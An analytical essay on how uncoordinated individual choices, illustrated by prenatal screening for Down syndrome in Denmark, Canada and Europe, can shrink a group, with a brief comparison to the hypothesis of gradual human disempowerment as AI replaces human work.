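# How uncoordinated individual choices can eliminate a group, and what this means for gradual human disempowerment

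## How separate choices can add up to the loss of a group

A group of people can shrink, or lose its place in a society, without anyone deciding that it should. Prenatal screening for Down syndrome, a genetic condition that causes learning disability, is a well-documented case. Health services in many countries offer pregnant women a test for the condition, and where good records exist, most women who learn that the fetus has it end the pregnancy. Together, these private decisions have reduced the number of children born with Down syndrome in several countries, including Denmark, where the state offers screening to every pregnant woman.

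Judging from public debate rather than polls, few people in wealthy countries say they want a world without Down syndrome. Yet private decisions have moved some of those countries towards one. Even the sociologists Thomas and Rothman (2016), who sharply criticise screening in *Keeping the Backdoor to Eugenics Ajar?*, reject the idea of a "plot" to eliminate fetuses with the condition and decline to blame pregnant women or doctors. This raises the questions of how such a large effect can come about when nobody planned it, and whether something similar could happen to people in general as firms and governments hand more of their work to AI. No published work appears to compare the two cases in detail, so anyone comparing them has to draw on separate literatures.

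### Down syndrome and the path from test to decision

A person with Down syndrome has an extra copy of chromosome 21. The main effects, according to Powell-Hamilton's *Down Syndrome (Trisomy 21)*, are slower physical and mental development, distinctive features of the head and face, and often short stature. Heart conditions and problems with sight and hearing are also more common, according to *Down’s syndrome, Edwards’ syndrome and Patau’s syndrome*, a leaflet that England's National Health Service (NHS) gives to pregnant women. About 5% of babies with Down syndrome die before their first birthday, but most people with it live into their sixties or longer. With support, many more adults than in the past hold jobs and live in homes of their own choosing. As Thomas and Rothman point out, one fetus with the condition may not survive the pregnancy while another child with it may graduate from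 college, and prenatal tests do not show how severe the effects will be.

About 1 in 700 babies in the United States, or about 6,000 a year, is born with Down syndrome, according to the Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *Environmental Public Health Tracking*. The chance rises steeply with the mother's age. In ten California counties in 2018–2020, the rate was 6.2 per 10,000 live births for mothers aged 25 to 29 and 109.9 for mothers aged 40 and over, according to the California Department of Public Health's *What is Trisomy 21?*

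Two kinds of test come before any decision. A screening test estimates the chance that the fetus has a condition, and health services can offer it to many women because it carries little or no risk. A diagnostic test establishes whether the fetus has the condition, but it requires putting a needle into the womb.

In England, prenatal screening for Down syndrome and two rarer, much more severe conditions begins with the "combined" or "quadruple" test. A woman gets a "higher chance" result if the test puts the chance of Down syndrome, or of one of the other two conditions, above 1 in 150. UK NSC's *Update on the evaluative rollout of NIPT in England* (2023), a post from the committee that advises British ministers on screening, gives this threshold. The label can mislead, because for a woman right at the threshold there is still a 149 in 150 chance that the fetus does not have the condition.

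She can stop there, go straight to a diagnostic test, or take a second and far more accurate screening test, non-invasive prenatal testing (NIPT), which uses a sample of her blood. During pregnancy the placenta releases some of its DNA into the mother's bloodstream, and a laboratory checks whether the sample holds more material from chromosome 21 than it should. Thomas and Rothman report that NIPT detects about 99% of pregnancies with Down syndrome. For a woman who has just had a higher-chance result from NIPT, it matters more how often such a result is right. According to the NHS leaflet, this is 90% or more for Down syndrome, so up to one in ten women with that result is carrying a fetus without the condition.

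Only a diagnostic test can show for certain whether the fetus has the condition. Chorionic villus sampling takes a little tissue from the placenta, usually between 11 and 14 weeks of pregnancy. Amniocentesis takes fluid from around the fetus, usually after 15 weeks. About 1 in 200 women who have either test miscarry because of it. The first results arrive in about three days, and if they confirm the condition, the woman decides whether to continue the pregnancy. She may have taken every test just for information, with no thought of ending the pregnancy.

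In 2012 doctors in England and Wales diagnosed Down syndrome before birth in 1,259 fetuses, and women ended 90% of those pregnancies. Thomas and Rothman cite this figure from the national register and add that the yearly rate stayed between 88% and 94% from 1989 to 2012. The rate covers only pregnancies with a confirmed diagnosis. It leaves out women who decline screening, so we cannot tell from the rate alone how far births of children with Down syndrome have fallen.

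The leaflet correctly tells readers, "It is your decision," but other people decided that screening would be offered, which conditions it would cover and where the threshold would lie. The NHS added NIPT to its programme in June 2021 after a recommendation from the national committee, and it became part of the standard pathway on 1 April 2026, as the revision notes to *Down’s syndrome, Edwards’ syndrome and Patau’s syndrome* (2026) record. These are upstream decisions, meaning choices by a government, firm or profession that set the options, defaults and prices within which individuals then choose. None of them was a decision to have fewer people with Down syndrome, but they all affect how many there will be.

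### How an outcome can arise that nobody chose

In the classic demonstration, *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), the economist Thomas Schelling asked how much separation between two groups individual choice could produce by itself. He took a row of 70 people, 35 from each group, in random order. Each person wants at least half of their eight nearest neighbours, four on each side, to belong to their own group. This demand is mild, since a row in which the two groups alternate person by person would satisfy everyone.

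At the start, 26 of the 70 people are dissatisfied. They move in order from left to right, each to the nearest spot that meets their demand. These moves make some previously content people dissatisfied, because a neighbour from their own group may leave or one from the other group may arrive. At the end of the round, eight people are newly dissatisfied, and they move too. Everyone is then content, and the row consists of six solid blocks of about 12 people each. On average, 81.5% of a person's neighbours belong to the same group, although people asked for only half, and 30 of the 70 have no neighbours from the other group.

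Schelling concluded that one usually cannot infer people's motives from the pattern their choices produce. He wrote that "unregulated behavior does not necessarily reflect preferences about its results". By the same reasoning, a fall in Down syndrome births due to screening is not evidence either way about whether parents want people with Down syndrome to disappear.

Schelling's model shows only that uncoordinated choices could produce segregation. He deliberately left out organised discrimination and the sorting of rich from poor, granted that both might matter more than his own mechanism, and warned that the three are hard to separate. *The Schelling Model* (2012), a short online note that admires the model, says it has nothing to do with how racial segregation in America actually arose. Other accounts of uncoordinated choice need the same caution, because a pattern that individual choices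 could have produced may in fact have been imposed from above. The model also doesn't show a group disappearing, since Schelling's row has 35 members of each group at the end, as it did at the start. Second languages, which he mentions only in passing, are a closer example. They survive or die out largely through the everyday choices of speakers, although decrees and school curricula have some influence.

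"The Tyranny of Small Decisions", a 1966 essay by the economist Alfred Kahn, is the better-known account of how something people value can disappear. Kahn's example was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York, a story retold in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016). The train was slow and uncomfortable, but it was the only reliable way into town in all weather. People drove, flew or took the bus when they could, and counted on the train for the days when they couldn't. Ticket sales no longer covered the cost of the service, and the line closed in May 1959. The closure dismayed people even though they had mostly stopped using the train.

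Kahn traced the problem to a difference in scale between the travellers' decisions and the railway's. Each traveller was deciding about one trip, which could not by itself determine the railway's survival, while the railway was deciding once and for all whether to run the service. Nobody asked the travellers whether they wanted to keep it, and Kahn argued that a hundred people whose purchases bring about an outcome might not have voted for it. He proposed asking how much each person would have pledged per year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the service running. If the pledges would have exceeded what people actually spent on fares, the closure was a market failure.

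The ecologist William Odum applied the idea outside markets in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1982). Between 1950 and 1970, almost half the marshland on the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts disappeared as hundreds of small tracts were converted. Odum thought the public would probably have voted to preserve the marshes, but he cited no survey. This is a weak point in arguments of this type, because they must show both that nobody chose the outcome and that people would have rejected it if asked, and the second is much harder to establish.

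The second claim is plausible in Ithaca's case, because the people who made the small decisions also lost the train service. It is less clear for screening. Parents who end a pregnancy after a diagnosis may regret, welcome, or be indifferent to the combined result of many such decisions, and no vote has been held to find out.

### Fewer members, less standing, and replacement

The "loss" of a group can mean that it loses members, that it loses standing, or that its members lose their role. Standing is how far law, institutions and other people must take the group's interests into account. Members lose their role when someone or something else does what they used to do.

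A group's size, its members' rights and the roles they hold can change independently. Births of children with Down syndrome can fall in the same decades in which people with the condition gain schooling, jobs and legal protection. The NHS leaflet describes opportunities for inclusion as greater than ever before, though it doesn't measure them. A bookkeeper whose employer switches to software loses only that role, at least at first. The bookkeeper can still vote, and the country's population is unchanged.

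The serious disputes are about whether one loss leads to another. Some critics of screening fear that as fewer people have a condition, those who remain will lose services, allies and public concern. This is the loss-of-support argument, in which a group loses standing because its numbers fall. The worry about AI is that humans will lose standing because they lose their roles, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

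Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that humans could lose influence over the economy, culture and states step by step as AI replaces them, without a takeover by machines. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that these systems serve people tolerably well partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation. They call this implicit alignment, as distinct from the explicit control people exercise when they vote or choose what to buy. They argue that if AI does the work, this dependence fades and explicit control weakens with it. In the worst case, people could no longer secure even basic necessities. No one has to intend this, because a firm that replaces staff to keep up with its competitors is deciding only about its own staff. Gradual disempowerment is a hypothesis about the future, so one reason to look closely at the fall in Down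 syndrome births is that it has already happened.

### Six questions to put to each case

Asking the same six questions about embryo selection, sex selection, cochlear implants and the replacement of people by AI shows how each resembles and differs from prenatal screening.

1. Who chooses, and do the choosers belong to the group? In Schelling's row everyone who moves is a member of one of the groups and lives with the result. Prospective parents mostly do not have Down syndrome themselves, so the people who decide and the people whose numbers fall are different. The managers and customers who choose AI over a human worker are human, which puts them nearer to Ithaca's travellers.

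2. What does each choice remove? It may be a pregnancy, an embryo in a laboratory, a child's likely use of sign language or somebody's job, and it would be foolish to treat these as equivalent. People who disagree about the moral status of a fetus can still agree on the number of births.

3. Was there an upstream decision? Where a ministry or a company set the terms, "nobody chose this" is at best half true. There is also somebody to hold responsible, and somebody who could set different terms.

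4. Does each loss make the next more likely? In Schelling's row it often does, because a person who leaves can make the neighbours want to leave too. That is reinforcing feedback. Feedback can also be correcting, as when scarcity makes the remaining members of a group more sought after, and then the process may stop well short of elimination.

5. What happens to those who remain? This is the question about standing, and a falling headcount does not answer it. It needs evidence of its own, on survival, schooling, services, law and the attitudes of other people.

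6. What has slowed or reversed the process? Odum was gloomy about this. The agencies with the authority to take the large decision, he thought, tend to leave it to the lower levels by default. Schelling allowed for more luck. Many bad arrangements last until a heroic effort shifts them, but now and then a simple device moves everybody at once, and his example was daylight saving time.

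## Denmark's national offer of screening and the fall in Down syndrome births

Denmark at first decided which women to offer prenatal diagnosis by comparing the cost of testing with the public money it would save. The Danish Council on Ethics' history *Det fosterdiagnostiske program i Danmark* gives the estimates that a committee of the Ministry of the Interior published in 1977. Testing 3,521 women aged 35 and over each year would cost 9.5 million kroner and prevent the births of 21 children with Down syndrome, whose care would cost the public about 13 million. Testing women aged 30 to 34 would cost about 27 million and save 12 million. The committee would in principle have liked to offer a diagnostic test to every pregnant woman, but because of the cost, doctors offered it mainly to women of 35 and over for more than twenty years.

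By 2000, practice had moved away from this rule. Ekelund, Jørgensen and colleagues report in *Impact of a new national screening policy for Down’s syndrome in Denmark* (2008) that fewer than half of women aged 35 or more had a diagnostic test that year. About one in five pregnant women of any age had an ultrasound scan that measures the fold at the back of the fetus's neck, which tends to be thicker in Down syndrome. Some hospital departments had started offering these scans without waiting for national rules.

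The National Board of Health replaced the age rule in September 2004. Its new guidelines recommended that doctors offer every pregnant woman information about the tests and, if she wanted it, a screening test in the first three months. The test combines her age, the fetus's neck measurement and the levels of two substances in her blood to estimate the chance that the fetus has Down syndrome, such as 1 in 1,250. Doctors would then offer a diagnostic test to women whose chance was above a cut-off, for example 1 in 300.

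All 15 Danish counties chose to follow the guidelines, and they and their hospitals paid for the ultrasound machines, laboratory equipment and staff. Nine counties offered the test by January 2005, 13 a year later and all 15 by June 2006. Denmark was the first country to offer the test free to every pregnant woman, according to Lou, Petersen and colleagues (2018) in *National screening guidelines and developments in prenatal diagnoses and live births*.

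### What happened to births

Ekelund and colleagues tracked the change using data from 19 hospital departments and the national register of chromosome tests, covering about 65,000 pregnancies a year. They estimated from the mothers' ages that, with no prenatal testing, Danish women would have had 132 children with Down syndrome in 2005 and 135 in 2006. The actual numbers were 31 and 32, down from between 55 and 65 a year from 2000 to 2004.

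The screening test did about as well as the Board had hoped. Its detection rate, the share of screened women carrying a fetus with Down syndrome who got a higher-chance result, was 86% in 2005 and 93% in 2006. Its false positive rate, the share of other screened women who got that result, was 3.9% in 2005 and 3.3% in 2006. Because doctors now chose whom to test using screening results, a better guide than age, the number of diagnostic tests fell by more than half, from 7,524 in 2000 to 3,510 in 2006.

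It helps to multiply the steps together for 2006. That year 84.4% of pregnant women had the screening test, the test picked out 93% of affected pregnancies, and 89.7% of women with a higher-chance result went on to a diagnostic test. Suppose that 95% of those with a confirmed diagnosis ended the pregnancy. Then the share of expected births that would not take place is

0.844 × 0.93 × 0.897 × 0.95 ≈ 0.67

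and about 45 of the 135 expected children would still be born. Every step in this chain looks close to complete, yet a third of the pregnancies get through it.

The true figure was 32, partly because only 92 of the 117 prenatal diagnoses in 2006 followed a higher-chance result. Of the other 25, eight came from 600 women who had a diagnostic test because of their age, and most of the rest came from women with a family history, a later blood test or a suspicious later scan. About a quarter of fetuses with Down syndrome miscarry between screening and term, so these 25 diagnoses correspond to about 19 births.

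Diagnoses by other routes are only part of the explanation. There also seem to have been fewer cases than the mothers' ages implied. Adding three-quarters of the 117 diagnoses to the 32 births gives about 120, which is 15 short of the expected number. Ekelund and colleagues suspected that the shortfall was due to chance or to a few cases that doctors had yet to report. The chain of percentages also overstates the screening test's effect, because some of the older women, who were at highest risk, skipped it and went straight to a diagnostic test. With 120 as the starting point, diagnoses after a higher-chance result account for about 69 fewer births and diagnoses by other routes for about 19, which leaves 32.

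Ekelund and colleagues correctly conclude that the new policy halved the number of children born with Down syndrome, but the old policy had already halved it. In 2000 there were 55 births, against 121 expected without selective termination. The reduction rate, the percentage by which births fall below the expected number, was about 55% before the guidelines and about 76% in 2006.

The yearly register figures that Det Etiske Råd prints show which step changed. For 2005 and 2006, the numbers of births and diagnoses are within two of those Ekelund and colleagues used, but the number of diagnostic tests in 2006 is 130 higher than theirs.

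| Year | Diagnostic tests | Down syndrome found before birth | Pregnancies ended after that | Live births with Down syndrome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 7,526 | 79 | 78 | 55 |
| 2001 | 7,218 | 72 | 71 | 60 |
| 2002 | 7,139 | 75 | 74 | 56 |
| 2003 | 6,463 | 73 | 73 | 65 |
| 2004 | 5,004 | 95 | 95 | 61 |
| 2005 | 3,793 | 130 | 126 | 32 |
| 2006 | 3,640 | 119 | 117 | 33 |
| 2007 | 3,407 | 121 | 119 | 27 |

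Women ended 391 of 394 pregnancies (about 99%) after a diagnosis of Down syndrome from 2000 to 2004, and 362 of 370 (about 98%) from 2005 to 2007. The rate barely changed, so a shift in what parents did with a diagnosis can't explain the drop in births. Far more parents got a diagnosis each year in the second period, because doctors had begun to offer screening to all pregnant women.

### Why births levelled off

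Lou and colleagues examined register data from 1973 to 2016. After the sudden fall, Down syndrome births stayed between 23 and 35 a year for more than a decade. They attribute the marked shifts more to national guidelines, and clinics' adherence to them, than to the steady improvement of the tests. The new test and the new guidelines arrived together, so comparing births before and after cannot fully separate their effects. But the neck scan was in use in and around Copenhagen from the late 1990s, and the national number of Down syndrome births did not fall until screening was offered nationwide.

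Most of the children in this remaining group were diagnosed only after birth. *Moral Adherers* (Heinsen 2018), a study of pregnant women in Copenhagen, breaks down the register's figures for 2011. In 24 of that year's 29 births, the parents had not known because they had no screening or because it missed the condition. Two of the other five diagnoses came too late for a legal abortion. The remaining three couples knowingly continued a pregnancy they could have ended, in a year with 147 prenatal diagnoses.

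The Copenhagen Post's *More Danes choosing to keep Down’s Syndrome babies* reports that 13 couples continued the pregnancy in 2017, against only two in 2014 and 2015. Olav Bjørn Petersen, a doctor at Aarhus University Hospital who worked on both register studies, was wary of explaining the rise without having spoken to the families, but he mentioned that the hospital now cooperated more closely with the national Down syndrome association and that couples could visit a family before deciding. The association thought better information had helped. More couples who had struggled to conceive may also have been keeping the pregnancy. Thirteen is a small number, but this is the closest thing to a correcting force in the Danish record, and it came from parents of children with the condition.

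The Copenhagen Post's *Record low numbers of children with Down Syndrome being born* reported that 18 children with Down syndrome were born in 2019, the lowest count since the register began in 1970, and that seven of them had been diagnosed before birth. The low count is weak evidence of a further fall. Catholic News Agency (2020) quoted a comment that it was probably a random fluctuation in already small numbers, and with an average of around 30 births, chance alone will often move the count by five or six in either direction.

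First counts also tend to rise. DKNyt's *Kun 20 nyfødte med Downs syndrom i 2011*, a Danish news report, gave 20 births for 2011, but Heinsen later found 29. The same report added four births to the 2010 figure because doctors diagnosed some children only the following year. However, Det Etiske Råd reproduces a chart with slightly fewer than 20 births in 2018, so 2019 may not have been an outlier.

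The numbers are even smaller in Iceland, the extreme case, where two or three children with Down syndrome are born each year. Between 80% and 85% of pregnant women there have screening, and nearly all of those with a confirmed diagnosis end the pregnancy. These figures come from *Declining birth rates of children with Downs Syndrome in the Nordic countries*, an article by the United Nations' information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC). In it, Ástríður Stefánsdóttir, a physician and ethicist at the University of Iceland, warns that it takes about ten years to see a real shift in so small a population. With an average of 2.5 births a year, chance alone would produce a year with none about once every twelve years, so a claim that Iceland has "eliminated" Down syndrome could easily be based on one such year.

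### What the state decided

The Danish government never set a target for the number of children with Down syndrome, and the screening programme's official aim changed considerably after 1977. In that year, a committee wanted to prevent the birth of children with lifelong disabilities, for the sake of families and public budgets. By 1994 the National Board of Health described the purpose as giving women and couples a sound basis for their own decisions. In May 2003 the Danish parliament went further and declared that the purpose was "not to prevent children with serious diseases from being born" but to help pregnant women make their own choices.

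The Board reasoned that if prevention was no longer the aim, there was no basis for organising the tests as a public screening programme. It concluded that a doctor should first find out whether a woman wanted to hear about prenatal testing, and give her neutral information only if she did.

The results look much like those of a screening programme anyway. In 2018, 92.4% of women expecting a single child had the first-trimester scan. Seven members of Det Etiske Råd had already concluded in 2009 that the offer had not fulfilled parliament's intentions and had become general screening. The Board revised the guidelines in 2017, partly to strengthen the element of choice. Much of the revision was to the wording, with "chromosome error" replaced by "chromosome deviation" and, in the leaflet for parents, "risk" replaced by "probability".

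Schwennesen, Svendsen and Koch argue in *Beyond informed choice* (2008) that the cut-off implied a preventive aim. When the Board issued its guidelines, doctors put the risk of miscarriage from a diagnostic test at about 1%. A woman with a 1 in 200 chance of carrying a fetus with Down syndrome would be offered a test that was twice as likely to cause a miscarriage as to find the condition. The Board's 1994 rules had tried to balance the two risks by requiring a chance of at least 1% for women who did not qualify by age or history. A lower threshold finds more cases but causes more miscarriages. By choosing one, the paper argues, the Board had implicitly judged the birth of a child with Down syndrome to be the worse outcome.

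I agree that somebody had to make a value judgement here and that Danish officials never debated it openly. It is less clear whether that judgement was preventive.

A woman may not regard the two outcomes as equal. The cut-off only determines who is offered a diagnostic test, and 10–20% of women with a higher-chance result declined it in 2005 and 2006. The new method also led to fewer miscarriages per diagnosis. Using the same 1% assumption, Ekelund and colleagues estimated that tests done because of age in those two years led to 23 diagnoses and 16 miscarriages of fetuses with normal chromosomes, while tests done after a higher-chance result led to 193 diagnoses and 31 such miscarriages.

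The state also had to approve most terminations after a prenatal diagnosis. In these years Danish women could have an abortion on request only up to the twelfth week, and most of these terminations came later, as Heinsen noted in subsequent work. After that point, a woman had to apply to a committee of two doctors and an official with legal or social training, who all had to agree. In 2008 the committees received 460 applications that cited a serious condition in the fetus, such as Down syndrome, and refused nine. An appeal board later reversed three of the refusals.

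### Routine and choice in the clinic

Schwennesen spent six weeks in a Danish ultrasound clinic in 2005 and interviewed 14 couples who had the screening test. All of them saw the test as an offer one could not refuse. One woman, called Patricia in the study, had accepted it along with the midwife and the check-ups: "We accept the whole package." She had not thought about what she would do if the result was bad.

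Heinsen heard much the same in 2011 from 12 women in Copenhagen, where she also watched 28 screening sessions. The women said that nobody had presented screening as a choice, and many had not considered that they could decline. None of them spoke of coercion. They trusted the health service to offer only what was useful, and several described abortion after a diagnosis as an option that "the system" had given them. Heinsen calls them "moral adherers" because they followed an established path and left much of the responsibility for it with the health service.

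The scan's other uses help to explain why it feels routine. It confirms that the fetus is alive, shows whether there is more than one and is used to set the due date. Many couples also see their child for the first time at the scan. "Mostly we are there to have a picture," one of Heinsen's interviewees said. A woman can have the scan without the Down syndrome assessment, but she has to know that she can ask for this.

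These are small studies of women who had all accepted screening, and Heinsen was not present when their doctors first described it. Surveys give a more favourable picture. In one that Det Etiske Råd describes, 4,111 women answered factual questions about the test. Around nine in ten understood its basic idea and the main condition it looks for, but only 16% to 43% correctly answered questions about its accuracy and the other conditions it might reveal. Another study classed 80% of women as having made an informed choice, meaning that they knew the relevant facts, acted in line with their own attitude to screening and did not regret their choice later in the pregnancy. Its researchers acknowledged that the figure might be too high. A woman could also meet these criteria if her attitude to screening came from the health service offering it, which is the possibility that interests Heinsen.

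Some women do refuse, and most seem to do so deliberately. In *Characteristics of first-trimester screening of non-responders in a high-uptake population* (2016), a survey of Danish women who had not had the test, 82% of respondents said their main reason was that they would keep the child whatever the result. Few of those asked replied, so women who had missed the offer may be under-represented.

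The strain is greater after a diagnosis. In *Shouldering Death*, Heinsen (2022) collected 16 accounts of selective abortion and describes the days after the diagnosis as intense and often very fast-moving. Grete Fält-Hansen, who heads the Danish Down syndrome association, told reporters in 2020 that many parents switch to "autopilot" after a diagnosis. She wanted the health authorities to give parents more complete and up-to-date information.

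The national offer arguably enlarged women's freedom. Under the old rule, a woman of 30 had no general right to a test that a woman of 35 could have, for financial reasons. Dondorp, de Wert and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomy and prevention*, defend screening for conditions like Down syndrome because it lets women decide for themselves whether they can accept the prospect of a child with extensive medical needs. On this view, the programme succeeds if women get a real choice, and a fall in births is a foreseeable effect but not a measure of success. Surveys cited in *Reasons for non-participation in malformation scans in Denmark* found that most people view prenatal screening favourably, which fits this account. Some women were also seeking out neck scans before 2004, when the state did not yet offer them.

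Dondorp and colleagues argue, however, that even subtle pressure undermines the justification for offering screening. Schwennesen and colleagues doubt that the Danish programme can avoid such pressure, because an offer from a trusted health service already suggests what a responsible parent does. They see the language of choice as another way of governing people, which also makes couples responsible for a decision they would often rather share with professionals.

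Danish women may accept screening because they want the information, or because clinics make it easier to go along with the test than to decline it. High uptake is compatible with both explanations. England had a similar free offer in 2011, and according to Heinsen 68% of women took it, compared with at least 90% in Denmark. This suggests that a universal offer does not by itself produce uptake as high as Denmark's, but it doesn't show whether Danish women want the information more or Danish clinics make the test harder to decline. A trial that randomly varied how doctors introduced the subject could distinguish between these explanations.

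The Danish choices were therefore uncoordinated only in a limited sense. Couples decided separately, and no official told them what to do with a diagnosis, but the state designed, paid for and monitored the screening system, and Down syndrome births fell when the state widened it. Stefánsdóttir makes the same distinction for Iceland. She thinks a couple's choice should remain private and have support, but that which tests the health service offers is a political question, and that people with disabilities and their families should have a central voice in it. She says nobody pays attention to them at present.

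## Fewer births and longer lives in Canada, Europe and the United States

Canadian women now have fewer than half as many children with Down syndrome as their ages would predict, yet Canada has over four times as many people with the condition as in 1950. The country keeps no official count, and advocacy groups' figures used to vary widely. *People living with Down syndrome in Canada* (De Graaf, LaChance and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the population was 5,138 in 1950 and 22,367 in 2020, and that it would have been 30,922 in 2020 if nobody had ended a pregnancy because of the condition.

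### How the estimate works

Brian Skotko, the study's senior author, describes the method in Mass General Brigham's *Research Spotlight*. As in the Danish study, the researchers calculated expected births from mothers' ages. They took actual births from programmes that monitor birth defects, and used modelling to fill gaps in the data. They estimated about 418 births in 2020 and a reduction rate of 54%, which implies roughly 900 expected births.

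To estimate from births how many people with Down syndrome were alive, they built a survival curve for each year of birth, which gives the share of children still living at each later age, and added up the survivors. They inferred the curves from infant mortality in the general population, assuming that where more babies die in their first year, medical care is poorer and children with Down syndrome die younger too. The results matched national statistics on the ages at which people with the condition had died.

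The expected number assumes that mothers would have been the same ages without screening, and this weakness is hard to fix. Bryant, a health researcher at the University of Leeds who has a brother with Down syndrome, suggests in *What is so complicated about prenatal testing for Down syndrome?* (2021) that knowing about screening may affect when women have children. If some women waited longer because they could have a test, then without screening Canada would have had younger mothers and fewer than 900 expected births, so 54% is too high.

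### Why the population grew anyway

In the Canadian model, half of the children with Down syndrome born in 1950 died by about the age of four. The median lifespan was about 53 years for those born in 1970 and has been 59 since 2000. Early heart surgery and better treatment of malformed bowels explain much of the improvement in children's survival, according to *Neonatal mortality and morbidity in Down syndrome*, a Dutch study.

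As a result, a group that once consisted mostly of children now includes many middle-aged people. In 1950, 84% of Canadians with Down syndrome were under 20 and fewer than 1% were 40 or over. By 2020, 38% were under 20 and 30% were 40 or over. Over that period, the number under 20 doubled to about 8,500, and the number aged 40 or over grew from a few dozen to about 6,700.

Longer lives can offset fewer births only while lives keep getting longer. If births hold steady, a population settles at about the yearly number of births multiplied by the average length of life. With 418 births a year and a median lifespan of 59 years, that is about 24,700 people, and probably somewhat fewer, since early deaths pull the average below the median. The group's population in Canada is already close to that level. The first large generation to survive childhood is also reaching the age at which many will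 die, since half of those born in 1970 would have died by about 2023.

In *Estimation of the number of people with Down syndrome living in Canada* (2025), De Graaf and colleagues find that the population's growth is slowing, which they call a probable sign of "a population contraction in the coming years". The population has not started to shrink, so the Canadian Down Syndrome Society is correct for now when it answers a question about a shrinking population with "Not shrinking, but changing" in *Advocating for the Rights of Canadians with Down Syndrome*.

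The same researchers estimate that the number of people with Down syndrome is already falling in Europe, Australia and New Zealand but still growing in the United States. The figures below come from their Canadian work, from two announcements by Skotko's hospital, Massachusetts General, including *The Impact of Selective Terminations on the Birth Rate and Population Levels* (2022), and from the Adult Down Syndrome Center's *People Living with Down Syndrome* (2024). The third column compares the number of people alive with the number there would have been without terminations.

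| Place | Reduction rate for births | Shortfall in people alive | People with Down syndrome | Recent trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 32% (2011–2015) | 21% | 220,186 (2018) | growing |
| Canada | 53% (2016–2020) | 28% | 22,367 (2020) | growing slowly |
| Europe | 54% (2011–2015) | 27% | about 419,000 (2015) | falling |
| Australia | 66% (2016–2020) | 42% | about 13,420 (2020) | falling |
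| New Zealand | 71% (2016–2020) | 37% | 3,065 (2020) | falling |

Everywhere, the shortfall in people is smaller than the shortfall in births, because many people alive today were born when screening was rare. As they die, the shortfall in people will grow, even if parents' choices do not change.

The table shows similar rates for Canada and Europe, but for different periods. In 2011–2015, Canada's rate was only 43%. The European rate is 54% for the whole continent and 62% without the former East bloc. The American rate is uncertain because estimates of Down syndrome births differ. Down Syndrome Education International, a charity whose head works on these studies, estimates about 5,000 a year, while the CDC's *Living with Down Syndrome* gives about 5,700. If the CDC's figure is right, the American reduction rate is lower than 32%.

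### Fewer than expected, or fewer than before

A reduction rate of 54% means that births were 54% below the number expected without terminations, not that births have halved. In Europe, the share of newborns with Down syndrome fell by only 11% over the 30 years to 2011–2015, although births in 2015 were more than 50% below the expected number (Down Syndrome Education International, 2020). The expected number had risen because women were having children later. *Down syndrome screening and diagnosis practices in Europe, United States, Australia* (Wilmot, de Graaf and colleagues, 2023) reports that the number of children with Down syndrome that Europeans would have had without terminations rose by 44% between 1991 and 2015. The number of selective terminations rose by about 347%.

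The Netherlands shows how the two trends can cancel out. De Groot-van der Mooren, Tamminga and colleagues (2018), in *Older mothers and increased impact of prenatal screening*, estimated births from 2000 to 2013 using mothers' ages and national records of terminations. To allow for miscarriages, they assumed that 75% of pregnancies ended after amniocentesis would have reached birth, and 68% of those ended after chorionic villus sampling, which takes place earlier. For 2013 the sum is

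384 − (93 × 0.75 + 128 × 0.68) ≈ 227

where 384 is the number of expected births and 93 and 128 are the terminations after each test. The 221 terminations therefore led to about 157 fewer births.

The reduction rate rose from 29% to 41% over these years, but the share of babies born with Down syndrome stayed at about 13.6 per 10,000. The number of these babies fell from 284 to 227 because the Dutch were having fewer children overall. A report using the same table could therefore correctly describe a decline, a plateau or a growing effect of screening, depending on which figure it cited.

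The plateau may not have happened. A later study with many of the same researchers, *Does non-invasive prenatal testing affect the livebirth prevalence of Down syndrome* (2021), combined laboratory data with earlier estimates and found that livebirth prevalence peaked at 15.9 per 10,000 in 2002 and fell to 9.9 in 2018, when the reduction rate was 55%. Even if births did hold steady for a while, later motherhood did not keep offsetting the growth of testing.

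In Scotland, the offsetting seems to have lasted longer. Sebire, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Total and live birth prevalence of singleton pregnancies with Down's syndrome*, linked national health records for 2000 to 2021 and found no trend in live births with Down syndrome, which averaged 9.5 per 10,000. Women aged 40 or over were more than 13 times as likely as women under 25 to have an affected pregnancy, but only about seven times as likely to have a baby with the condition. Older women were evidently more likely to get a diagnosis and end the pregnancy.

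However, the Scottish records miss many cases. When the researchers checked them against genetic test results for April 2019 to December 2020, the records included only 84 of 127 affected pregnancies, or 66%, so the true rate is higher than 9.5. Recording also seems to have worsened in most areas from 2017, so births could have risen even if the records show no increase.

In Norway, too, the share of Down syndrome pregnancies that women ended rose from 20% to 55% between 1999 and 2021, while live births with the condition stayed at about 10.6 per 10,000, according to *Impact of National Screening Programs on Down syndrome prevalence and outcomes* (2026). Denmark, where such births roughly halved within a year of the national offer of screening, is thus unusual. In much of Europe, private choices have mainly prevented an increase in these births.

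The expected number is the right comparison for judging what screening does. But the number of people who actually have Down syndrome matters more to someone with the condition who hopes for classmates, a job scheme or a local support group.

### Why the rates differ so much

Within Europe, the reduction rate in 2011–2015 ranged from zero in Malta to 83% in Spain, or 84% in the researchers' more recent figures. According to DHIR's *World Birth Defects Day 2026* (2026), a notice from the Maltese health authority, Malta's total rate of Down syndrome, counting terminations and stillbirths, is close to the European Union average. Live births with Down syndrome are more common there because Malta does not allow abortion for fetal anomalies.

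Differences in law cannot explain the rest of the range. Sweden's rate was 40%, less than half of Spain's, although Swedish women could legally end such a pregnancy. In 2010 the US constitution still protected abortion in every state, but Medical Xpress (2017) reports that the reduction rate in nine states ranged from 26% in Indiana and Michigan to 52% in New Jersey.

The number of births depends on how many parents receive a prenatal diagnosis as well as what they do after it. *Avoidable under-5 mortality from congenital and genetic disorders* gives termination rates of 67% for the United States and over 90% for several European countries, so American parents terminate less often after a diagnosis. But if 67% of diagnosed pregnancies end in termination and births fall by only 32%, then about half of the pregnancies that would have reached birth were never diagnosed. In Norway, as in Denmark,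 the change over time came from more prenatal diagnoses. Norway's termination rate stayed at about 80%, while the share of cases found before birth rose from 18% to 70%.

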